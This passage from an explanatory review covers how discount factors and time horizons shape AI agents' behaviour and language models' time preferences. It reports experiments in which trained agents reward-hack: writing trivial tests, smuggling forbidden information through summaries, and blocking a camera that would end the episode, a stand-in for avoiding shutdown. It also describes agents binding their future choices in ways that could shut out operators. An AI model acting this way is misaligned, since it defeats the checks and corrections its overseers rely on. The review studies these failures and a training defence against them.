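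Suppose instead that there is no deadline, but at each step there is a 1% chance that someone stops the agent before it has cashed in. The average run is again 100 steps. Each step of waiting then multiplies the expected value by 1.02 × 0.99 × 0.99, which is slightly less than 1, so the same agent spends at once. If growth were 2.1% instead of 2%, waiting would be better.

### Waiting without end

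Few real opportunities keep growing by the same percentage, as the stock does. Hutter's example, which he sums up as "immortal agents are lazy", has a reward that rises toward a ceiling of 1. The agent can collect one reward, whenever it chooses. The reward at step k is (k − 1)/k, so it is 1/2 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 3. An agent that lives for m steps and weights them equally waits until step m. An agent that lives forever has no last step, so it waits forever and gets nothing.

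A constant discount factor prevents this kind of laziness, because the improvements from waiting shrink while each extra step of delay still reduces the reward's value by a fraction 1 − γ. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the reward when it reaches 3/4, and one with γ = 0.999 waits until it reaches 31/32.

Agents can also have reasons to put off unpleasant work. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study games in which a group must perform an unpleasant action a set number of times before a deadline, and each agent wants to do as little as possible. They find that a rational agent tends to delay its share. Discounting adds a second reason to delay. At γ = 0.9, five steps of work with a reward of −1 each total about −4.1 when discounted to the present if the agent starts now, but only −0.84 if it starts 15 steps later.

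In the *procrastination paradox*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2013, an agent delays forever even though waiting gains it nothing. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step with its program unchanged. It waits only if it can prove that the button will still be pressed.

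The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have proved that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can wait. The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

The agent's mistake is to trust its later self's proofs completely. Löb's theorem implies that a system of logic that assumes everything it proves is true can prove any statement. But an agent without that trust can't justify even harmless changes to its own program, because it can't show that a successor using the same logic will reason correctly. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. Such an agent does at least press the button, because it can't prove that leaving it for later is safe.

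Fallenstein and Soares's most promising partial solution gives the agent a discounted sum of rewards to maximise. Sufficiently distant rewards hardly affect the total, so the agent can compare plans over longer and longer finite stretches of time. For claims about such finite stretches, there is an endless series of logical systems in which each can safely trust the next. Fallenstein and Soares describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

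The paradox is a weak guide to how deployed agents will behave. One commenter in the online discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out that it needs an endless chain of successors, and another participant found it hard to take seriously for that reason. In a finite chain, the last agent has no successor to leave the button to, so it presses it. But a milder problem remains in finite cases. If the button has to be pressed by step 100, an agent that doesn't care when can correctly conclude at each of the first 99 steps that waiting is safe. It may then act at the last moment, with no time left to recover from a fault.

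### Agents that change their minds

The saver with γ = 0.99 sticks to its preferences, but other agents plan to act and then abandon the plan without having learned anything new. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an extreme example, using the same rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Its agent cares only about the current step and the next one. At every step it plans to take the slightly better reward at the next step, then delays again when that step arrives, so it never earns anything. A very short horizon therefore doesn't prevent endless delay if the horizon moves forward with the agent.

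Chess programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead also have moving horizons. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble because most strategy games don't reward delay in this way.

Hyperbolic discounting produces a more familiar change of mind. Take an agent that values a reward r at a delay of t days at

V = r/(1 + kt)

with k = 1 per day. On day 0, it can look forward to either 100 on day 30 or 150 on day 40. The first is worth 100/31 = 3.2 and the second 150/41 = 3.7, so it plans to wait for the 150. On day 30, the choice is between 100 now and 150 in ten days, which is worth only 150/11 = 13.6, so it takes the 100. The preference reverses on day 11. With a constant γ it would never reverse, because the comparison is always between 100 and 150γ^10. An agent with γ above about 0.96 waits for the 150, and a less patient one never plans to.

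Lattimore and Hutter prove that a way of discounting avoids such reversals in every environment if and only if the passage of time multiplies all the agent's weights on future dates by the same factor. A constant γ and a fixed deadline both meet this condition. A moving horizon fails because it gives weight to dates that used to have none. Hyperbolic discounting fails because the weight of day 40 relative to day 30 falls from 0.76 on day 0 to 0.09 on day 30. If the weights depend only on the delay, a constant γ is the only consistent choice, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small departures from the condition, such as rounding errors, can do the agent only a little harm.

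An agent can also stay consistent if its weights depend on its age. If it gives step k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), its effective horizon in Hutter's sense always equals its age, so after 1,000 steps it looks about 1,000 steps ahead. A growing horizon helps the agent learn. Trying an unfamiliar option reduces reward now, and the benefit comes later, so an agent with any constant γ below 1 may settle for an inferior option and never discover the better one. Hutter had earlier shown that, in environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent whose horizon grows without limit can eventually do as well as one that knew the environment from the start. The drawback for safety is that such an agent becomes more farsighted the longer it runs, without anyone changing its program.

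In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested some of these predictions in a simulation. At each step, a planning program could take a reward of 4 or work on a six-step task that gave a reward of 1,000 at the end. With γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the small reward, for a total of 792 over 200 steps. At 0.6 and above, it always did the long task, for a total of 33,000. At 0.5, it switched erratically between the two. At one setting, a version with hyperbolic discounting never started the long task, because at every one of the 200 steps it planned to take the small reward once more and start the task afterward. The program had a perfect model of its environment, so these results confirm the arithmetic but aren't evidence about agents that have to learn.

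An agent that foresees its own change of mind can plan around it. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) contrasts a naive smoker, who always intends to quit a little later and never does, with a sophisticated agent, who considers only plans its future selves will want to keep. Lattimore and Hutter treat those future selves as players in a game and prove that such a plan always exists in their setting. There may be several, and their agent with the two-step horizon could settle on taking the reward at either odd-numbered or even-numbered steps.

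The agent could also restrict its own later choices. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent would give up to 0.43 to make the 100 on day 30 unavailable. This may be less safe than wavering, because an agent that stops its later self from changing the plan may also stop its operator from changing it.

### Damage from short horizons

An agent that ignores the far future has no reason to hoard or preserve anything for it. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a simulated hopping robot that could observe its remaining time learned to jump forward efficiently and then throw itself to the ground as time ran out, a "photo finish" that gained a little extra distance. The fall carried no penalty because nothing counted afterwards. The short episodes did not cause this behavior, since a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million when the training procedure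 instead estimated the rewards that would have followed each cut-off.

A falling robot harms only itself, but an agent that manages a lake can also harm the people who will need its fish later. Suppose the lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. When it is full, the agent can fish carefully, taking 2 tonnes a day forever without reducing the stock. It can also use a trawler to take all 100 tonnes in a day, which empties the lake permanently. With a daily discount factor of γ, careful fishing is worth 2/(1 − γ) tonnes. At γ = 0.99 that is 200 tonnes, so the agent keeps fishing carefully. At γ = 0.97 it is only 67 tonnes, so the agent empties the lake on the first day. An agent that doesn't discount but has a deadline on day 50 fishes carefully for 49 days and empties the lake on the last. None of these agents gives any weight to the people who will need fish later. The patient agent preserves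 the stock only because doing so increases its own discounted catch.

Making the agent even more impatient can remove the danger, but only if the agent has to prepare before it can do the damage. Suppose the agent starts with a small boat that can catch only 2 tonnes a day, and would have to stop fishing for ten days to build the trawler.

| γ | Value of fishing carefully forever | Value of building the trawler and emptying the lake | Choice |
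|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 | Fish carefully |
| 0.9 | 20 | 35 | Empty the lake |
| 0.97 | 67 | 74 | Empty the lake |
| 0.99 | 200 | 90 | Fish carefully |

The agent destroys the lake if γ is between about 0.79 and 0.974, and the lake survives otherwise. A developer who lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.9 to discourage hoarding would therefore cause the agent to destroy the lake. The lower safe range also depends on how long the trawler takes to build. If the trawler is already in the harbour, shortening the horizon can't protect the lake, because the agent empties it on the first day at every γ below 0.98, including 0.

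## Training experiments that shorten the optimisation horizon

The agents in these models have a horizon written into their objective, so changing γ immediately changes their choices. Developers who train an agent can change only the horizon used in training, and then have to find out what the agent has learned. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *MONA* (2025) with language models and small simulated agents. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through behaviour its designer did not want.

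In *single-step* reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward on its own, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then gives the answer a good rating. *Multi-step* reward hacking takes at least two actions, none of which would earn the reward alone. For example, if the warehouse agent loses points for each customer complaint, it could take down the complaints form in January, then save money for months by shipping orders late. Taking down the form earns nothing in January, and shipping late would lose the agent points if the form were still there. An overseer may find this hard to spot, because each action can look harmless and the first one removes evidence of the harm the later ones do.

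### Myopic optimisation and approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum of rewards over the rest of the episode, so the savings from late shipping in March reinforce the January decision to take down the form. *Myopic optimisation* keeps only the reward for the current action, which is the same as setting γ to 0. It therefore stops reinforcing the decision to take down the form, but also stops reinforcing useful planning such as ordering paper to sell next week.

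MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", supplies the missing foresight through a second reward. At step i, the agent maximises

r_i^I + r_i^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, but has to judge the action without observing what it leads to. If an order of paper costs $200 today and the overseer expects it to bring in $260 next week, the action scores −200 + 260 = 60, and training reinforces it. An overseer who sees no business reason to take down the complaints form gives no approval for it, and doesn't have to guess what the agent might do next.

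Turner and colleagues' formula for changing the discount factor similarly rewards a shortsighted agent immediately for reaching a good position. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r^A equals the value of the best possible continuation, the myopic agent follows the optimal policy for the original reward, so it will exploit any loophole in that reward. MONA is therefore safer only if the overseer doesn't foresee the hacks or disapproves of them. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if r^A is the value of letting an expert take over after the action, the agent scores at least as well as the expert.

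Their Theorem 3.1 describes what the agent has an incentive to control. It uses a diagram with arrows from each action to the state it produces, and from each state to the next state and to its own reward. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward in its objective. Ordinary training includes every later reward in the objective, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. MONA includes only r_i^I and r_i^A, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two rewards and the state that its action immediately produces.

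The agent can still gain by manipulating the approval, for example by persuading a human rater that a bad action is good. The theorem also applies only to the incentives this training creates, not to any long-term planning a language model has already learned from human text.

### Writing tests and then code

One experiment had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output, and then wrote a program. A second copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 points per character. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer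 to leave room for improvement during training.

The researchers trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards. The only difference was whether the program's score also reinforced the tests that came before it.

For the first few hundred training steps, programs improved under both ordinary training and MONA. After about 500 steps, the models trained in the ordinary way were clearly reward hacking. Asked to sort a list, one wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and output, and a program that returned the list unchanged. A correct program would also have passed, but it would have scored 0.016 points lower because it was eight characters longer. The MONA model wrote a program that did sort the list. Ordinary training achieved higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on tests that the models had not written.

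It isn't obvious why MONA prevented the trivial tests. They are correct, so they should score as well as thorough ones, and they are easier to write. Filan (2025) raised this with Lindner, one of the paper's authors, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably had some preference for thorough ones, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. If a first step towards a hack scores the same as an honest step, myopic training favours neither, and the result depends on the model's existing tendencies. The scoring was the same under both methods, though, so the difference between them came from the horizon.

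MONA didn't stop single-step hacks. Models sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this. In another two-step task, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. Ordinary training taught it to smuggle forbidden information through the summary, but training with MONA did not.

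A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so the experiment could not show whether a shorter horizon prevents lasting collusion.

### Blocking the camera

The team varied the horizon step by step in a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in one box, which the camera then detects, ending the episode. But the agent can first block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

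Suppose that pushing in one box takes 6 steps and the whole trick takes 20. The intended route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 points and the trick earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. An agent that looks fewer than 6 steps ahead sees no reward and never starts. One that looks 6 to 19 steps ahead pushes in a single box, and one that looks 20 or more steps ahead blocks the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues found these three kinds of behaviour when they varied the horizon from 1 step to 50. The horizon the agent needed to do the task depended on the approval it received. When they calculated approval from a policy that pushes in only one box, even an agent with a one-step horizon behaved as intended. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon,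 but it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval.

One version of the experiment had four boxes and varied how many the agent needed to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the optimisation horizon could be before the agent used this trick. A developer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't calculate the longest safe horizon, and would have to choose a cautiously short one.

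A longer horizon doesn't always produce more reward or more hacking. In the paper's example, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. An agent can also end up performing a hack longer than its horizon if the first part happens to earn a high reward by itself.

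The agents in the horizon tests had a perfect model of the grid and calculated their best actions, so the results mostly confirm the arithmetic. The team also trained neural networks on the same task by trial and error, but only with the full horizon and a one-step horizon. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the final rates from the team's released data and then tried replacing the ideal approval with a learned one.

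| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Pushed in one box | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

To test whether MONA only kept the networks from discovering the trick, Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that always blocked the camera. After MONA training, the network stopped blocking the camera and pushed in one box.

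The last row of the table is much weaker evidence. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The agent failed at nearly everything, so it had little chance to hack. The approval came from two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted hacking. Training the second requires examples of the hack, but MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to know what the hack is.

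### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could try to improve the approval by checking what happens after each action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The hacking came back, even though the optimisation was still myopic, because the approval now contained the later reward. The model in training learned to describe some applicants more favourably than others, which led the fixed copy to use the forbidden information, though no one had taught it to.

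The paper ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is to approve only steps in plans the overseer could finish alone, but this is very restrictive. The main experiments used a looser rule, under which the overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent carries on. An overseer could also use a prediction market, where people bet on results. Traders who spotted a hack would bet on a high score, and the overseer would approve its first step without understanding it. If the overseer plays out every action in the real environment and rewards the final result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

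Approval can fail in the same way when an overseer bases it on imagined outcomes. Filan gave the example of an overseer who approves an agent's proposal for a new corporate structure because they foresee large profits but not the shady dealing behind them. An overseer who didn't foresee the profits wouldn't approve it for that reason, and one who foresaw both would reject it. Lindner agreed that this failure could happen, especially with prediction markets, but thought that people who imagine a plan step by step would seldom make this mistake.

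### What the agent may lose

Restricting an agent to plans that people find sensible also rules out good plans that they don't understand. The paper's example is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. A program that depended on human approval would probably not have learned to play it.

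Filan was less sure, because commentators at the time found the move strange but didn't dismiss it. He suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner expected MONA agents to exceed human ability in many fields, since people can often recognise a good research proposal they couldn't have written.

The experiments provide little evidence about how much shortening the optimisation horizon reduces an agent's useful performance. The team deliberately chose rewards with loopholes, so an agent that pursued them less effectively did better at the real task. With a sound reward, the same restriction might only make the agent worse.

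The MONA team did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to monitor agents and correct faulty rewards first, and to consider MONA once agents could hack their rewards in ways people can't detect, or if even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to demonstrate MONA in realistic settings but had not managed to, and that nobody would really build a coding agent the way they had.

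Developers would also have to decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner suggested making each step as long as possible without giving the agent enough time to cause a catastrophe. For example, an overseer might judge an agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. More capable agents can do more damage in an hour, so the step would have to shrink as they improve.

### Selection can bring the future back

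Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already shown, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, that setting γ to 0 doesn't reliably make a learner ignore the future. They built a game that an agent plays against its past self, choosing at each step to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by one point. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2, but an agent that maximises only its current reward should still defect every time.

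Simple learners with γ = 0 almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer training loop, which ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still ignored future rewards, but those that had cooperated one step earlier had higher scores when the loop compared them, so the loop copied those learners. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate.

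Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed without any outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time with γ = 0. It had mostly repeated its previous action, so its estimates gave cooperation credit for points that the previous action had earned.

This kind of delayed effect is harmless when a learner uses it to cooperate with itself, but a news recommender can use it to change its readers. Krueger and colleagues simulated readers who became more interested in whatever they saw. An outer loop made the recommender more accurate, partly by changing readers' interests and driving some types of reader away. The researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the delayed benefits of each learner's actions would go to a different learner. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

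Later researchers studied this danger in recommenders as "user tampering", which Farquhar and colleagues treat as a special case of reward hacking. The result also matters for MONA. If a company trained several agents myopically and then kept the one that made the most money over a year, that selection would add an outer loop, which could favour multi-step hacks that training had not rewarded.

### Agents that can see the clock

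*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, whose hopping robot threw itself forward as its time ran out, also tested how a visible time limit affects the risks an agent takes. In one simulation, a car in a queue is nine places from its exit and earns a reward only if it gets there in time. Staying in the queue gives it a 50% chance of moving forward one place. Overtaking raises that chance to 80%, but adds a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode.

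With plenty of time, the car can reach the exit safely. With only nine steps left, it has to advance on every step, which has a probability of 0.5⁹ (0.2%) if it stays in the queue and 0.8⁹ (13%) if it keeps overtaking. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to vary its risks with the time and distance left, while one that couldn't learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

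In a second test, an agent could jump for a reward of 1, but would then lose a point on every remaining step. The best plan is to jump at the last possible moment to avoid the losses. An agent that sees the clock can learn this plan, but an agent without a clock does best by never jumping. Hiding the time limit therefore removes some last-minute recklessness, but also makes the agent worse at tasks with a real deadline.

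The hopping robot learned to keep going after short training episodes because the procedure added an estimate of the rewards beyond each cut-off. MONA, by contrast, cuts each run into one-step episodes and leaves that estimate out, so training accounts for the future only through the overseer's approval.

### Direct tests of shutdown avoidance and resource-taking

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem implies that raising the discount factor γ increases the share of training-compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown. Few, if any, published experiments have trained otherwise identical agents with different values of γ or different episode lengths and then measured how often they avoid shutdown.

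The camera grid experiment comes close to testing shutdown resistance. The camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera disables the mechanism that would stop it. Agents with long horizons blocked it, while those with short horizons didn't. But the reward made blocking clearly worthwhile, since a second box added 1 point and each extra step subtracted only 0.01. The experiment doesn't show whether a longer horizon would make an agent resist shutdown without such an obvious gain.

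Evidence on taking resources from others is also mostly indirect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents to collect apples. Each agent could fire a beam at its rival, and two hits temporarily removed the rival from the game. The agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed a rival for longer. By default, γ was 0.99 and episodes lasted 1,000 steps.

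Firing gives no reward in itself, so an agent with γ = 0 would have no reason to do it. Suppose that each agent normally collects half an apple per step, and that an attacker collects nothing for the two steps it takes to remove a rival, then gets an extra quarter of an apple per step for 25 steps. Attacking increases the agent's discounted return only if γ is above about 0.82. An agent with γ = 0.8 would therefore leave its rival alone, but it would attack if the extra harvest were half an apple per step over the same 25 steps.

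## How language models weigh delay and keep track of time

Trainers set the discount factor for the apple-collecting agents, but researchers have to infer how much a language model discounts the future from its choices. Other experiments test whether a model detects that time is passing. An agent that gives full weight to the future may still miss a deadline if it can't track how much time is left.

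### Fitting a discount curve

A single choice shows little about how a model weighs delay. A model that prefers $1,000 in a year to $500 today might also have waited for much less than $1,000, so researchers vary one of the sums until the answer changes. Because models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, asked each question 100 times. They took the present value of the delayed reward to be the immediate sum at which a model chose each option half the time.

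Suppose a model is equally likely to take $600 today or $1,000 in a year. The hyperbolic formula V = r/(1 + kt) gives 600 = 1,000/(1 + 12k), so k is about 0.056 per month. An exponential curve with a discount factor of 0.6 per year fits this answer just as well, so a second delay is needed to tell the two apart. For $1,000 in five years, the hyperbolic curve predicts a present value of $231 and the exponential curve $78. Researchers collect answers for many delays, then use regression to find the curve that best fits them.

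When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and sums of $500 to $30,000 up to five years later, a hyperbolic curve fitted its answers closely and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across the models in the same 2025 comparison, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size and the exponential fit got worse. Larger models' preferences might therefore reverse as a date approaches. However, the comparison left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, and a good hyperbolic fit doesn't show that a model is patient, because patience depends on the curve's discount rate, k.

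### Are language models more patient than people?

The first tests found that language models were much less patient than people. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants and offered them 1,000 payment tokens in one month or a larger number 1 to 36 months after that, at yearly interest rates of 5% to 200%. GPT-3.5's choices depended on the delay but not on the payment, so it was no more likely to wait three extra years for 27,000 tokens than for 1,157. GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate but was still less patient than people, and asking it to explain its reasoning before choosing only narrowed the gap.

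Ross and colleagues tested nine models on payments delayed by up to 50 years. Only three passed a preliminary check that they preferred some money to none and valued a payment less the longer they had to wait. All three discounted delayed payments more steeply than people do.

In June 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues reported the opposite. They gave several models a standard 27-question survey, in which one question offers a choice between $31 today and $85 in a week, and found that the models' discount rates were 5 to 8 times lower than people's. When they told a small model to answer as a heroin user, its rate was 3 times lower.

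| | k per day | Extra reward needed to wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison group | 0.013 | 475% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 58% |

The last column, which extends the fitted curves to a full year, suggests that the two sets of researchers compared their models with very different people. The human studies that Goli and Singh cite all found yearly discount rates below 100%, and by that standard the models in the table are about as patient as people. The human group in the short survey may have looked so impatient because the survey used small sums, which people discount more steeply than large ones.

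The format of the questions also matters. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the survey, raising or lowering the delayed sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model's answer flipped. Qwen3-4B's median k was now 0.018, slightly above the human figure. When the researchers also asked it to reason in writing first, they found a flipping point for only 10 of the 27 questions. In one case, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, reasoning that it could use the money immediately. In another, while playing the heroin user, it argued for taking $47 today over either $924 or $925 in 160 days, but its final answer switched to the later payment at $925.

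Regression produces a value of k even when the answers behind it are this erratic. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted each model's tendency to wait against the delay and the size of the premium. For most models, including several that reason before answering, this tendency did not rise steadily with the premium and fall steadily with the delay, as it would under any ordinary form of discounting. Much of the conflict between studies may therefore come from fitting smooth curves to choices that don't follow one.

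### Choosing under a deadline

A deadline gives such a choice a right answer. In a second test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, a model chooses between $20,000 in 6 months and a payment of $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in 10 years, and most prompts also state a deadline. The researchers gave each of 30 models 960 prompts, varying the order of the options, their labels and the description of the situation. In 288 of these prompts, the deadline is one, two or five years, so only the $20,000 can arrive in time.

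In 47–53% of these cases, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that the team studied most closely, chose the payment that would arrive too late. Swapping the order of the options changed its choice at least 94% of the time, because it nearly always picked the first option. The size of the later payment made almost no difference. Several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the on-time payment in 95–100% of cases.

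Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models used a shortcut to choose between the payments. The models almost always chose the earlier payment when the deadline was less than 10 years away and the later one when it was exactly 10, as if they treated anything under 10 years as short-term. But a model that reasoned correctly would also switch at 10 years, because that is when the larger payment arrives. Moving that payment to year 7 would distinguish the two explanations, since only a model using the shortcut would still switch at 10. The researchers also point out that the smaller Claude models' answers depended on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away. Both payments would arrive before then, so this may only show a weak preference between them.

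The order of the options also distorted the results when the prompt gave no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the long-term payment 94% of the time when it came second and 17% of the time when it came first. The 55% average therefore mostly reflects position rather than a balanced preference.

Qwen3-4B had a much steadier preference. Without a deadline, it chose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months 97% of the time. Its survey answers predict the opposite choice, because the discount rate fitted to them (k = 0.0025 per day) makes the $100,000 worth about $9,900 today and the $20,000 about $13,700. A discount rate fitted to one set of questions can therefore fail to predict the same model's answers to another.

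### Changing a model's time preference

The simplest way to make a model more or less patient is to tell it to be. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) instructed 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. They showed each model eight numbered choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first one where it would wait. They converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so the instruction could change a model's discount factor by at most 0.33.

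Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both reason before answering, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, and Grok-3 gave the same answer every time. The two responsive models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. Some of the other models may have misunderstood the request for a question number, which would make them look unable to change their preferences.

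Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead altered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers at one layer of the model, and chose a pattern associated with long-term answers. The best setting multiplied the odds of a long-term completion by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% probability to 77%. Steering in the opposite direction made the model's open-ended writing focus on immediate problems. Slightly stronger steering in either direction made the text worse.

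The researchers call their steering evidence suggestive. It comes from one small model, and they leave multi-turn conversations and tool-using agents for later work. Even if steering reliably changed how a model answers questions about money, a developer would still need to know whether it changed what an agent does.

### From choices about money to conduct

In these tests, a model that chooses $85 in a week doesn't wait for the money or receive it, and has nothing to spend it on. Some of the investment prompts also describe a household or a committee, so the answers may reflect what the model has learned about sensible financial advice. An agent running a warehouse could advise customers to be patient with their savings and still spend all of its own money to meet Friday's sales target.

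*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that language models' stated preferences are often a poor guide to their choices in detailed scenarios. Even stable choices may have little effect on how well a model works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a test that keeps a task the same and changes only whether success would bring an outcome the model ranks high or low. Judges rate the work without knowing which outcome was on offer. The paper reports a gap between preferences and behaviour. It also cites earlier 2026 work in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

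Those experiments weren't specifically about delay. A more direct test would have an agent run the warehouse, offer it the shelving at different points before a deadline, and check whether its purchases match the discount rate fitted to its survey answers. Until researchers run a test like this, fitted rates are weak evidence about whether an agent will hoard, wait or plan for the long term.

### Negotiating against the clock

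An agent also can't plan around a deadline without information about how close it is. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a language model observes tokens, not elapsed time. The model can estimate elapsed time from the length of a conversation, or get it from a clock or timestamps if its operator provides them.

Some small models misjudge deadlines even when the prompt contains all the relevant times. Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, asked models questions such as whether a team could meet a 20-minute limit if the alert had come 25 minutes ago. Three models answered every question correctly in a conversational format, but their accuracy fell by 25 to 62.5 percentage points when the prompt required a yes or no in a fixed form. The test had only eight scenarios, so each answer changes a model's accuracy by 12.5 points. Some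 figures also conflict. Marín reports that two models always answered yes and had 0% accuracy, although yes was correct in half of the scenarios.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) reports a larger test of how models act as time runs out. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had to agree on salary, holidays and other terms within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The researchers deducted speaking time from the clock at 150 words per minute, so an average message of 93 words used up 37 seconds, and they told both agents about this rule.

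GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when the researchers stated the time limit only once, at the start, and in 32% when each message also included the number of seconds left. The offers were about as generous either way, but the agents accepted them more readily when they were shown the time left. The agents could bargain under a limit, since 98–100% of negotiations ended in a deal when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of seconds.

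The researchers also replaced the number of seconds left with a reminder, repeated on every turn, that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. Agents made the most deals overall with this reminder, though its advantage over the countdown was clear only at the longest of the three time limits. The reminder didn't include the time left and was the same on every turn, so the extra deals don't show that the agents were keeping track of time. They may simply have accepted offers sooner.

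In a later experiment, the researchers told the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move.

| Model | Limit stated once | Agent estimates the time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

(Share of negotiations that ended in a deal.)

Estimating the time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than an accurate countdown did, but it didn't help GPT-5-mini. Repeating the original limit on every turn, without saying how much of it remained, helped the first two models a little but didn't help GPT-5-mini. Agents also lose time when they reason at length. Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 31% of negotiations with its reasoning mode off and in none with it on, because it generated about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message.

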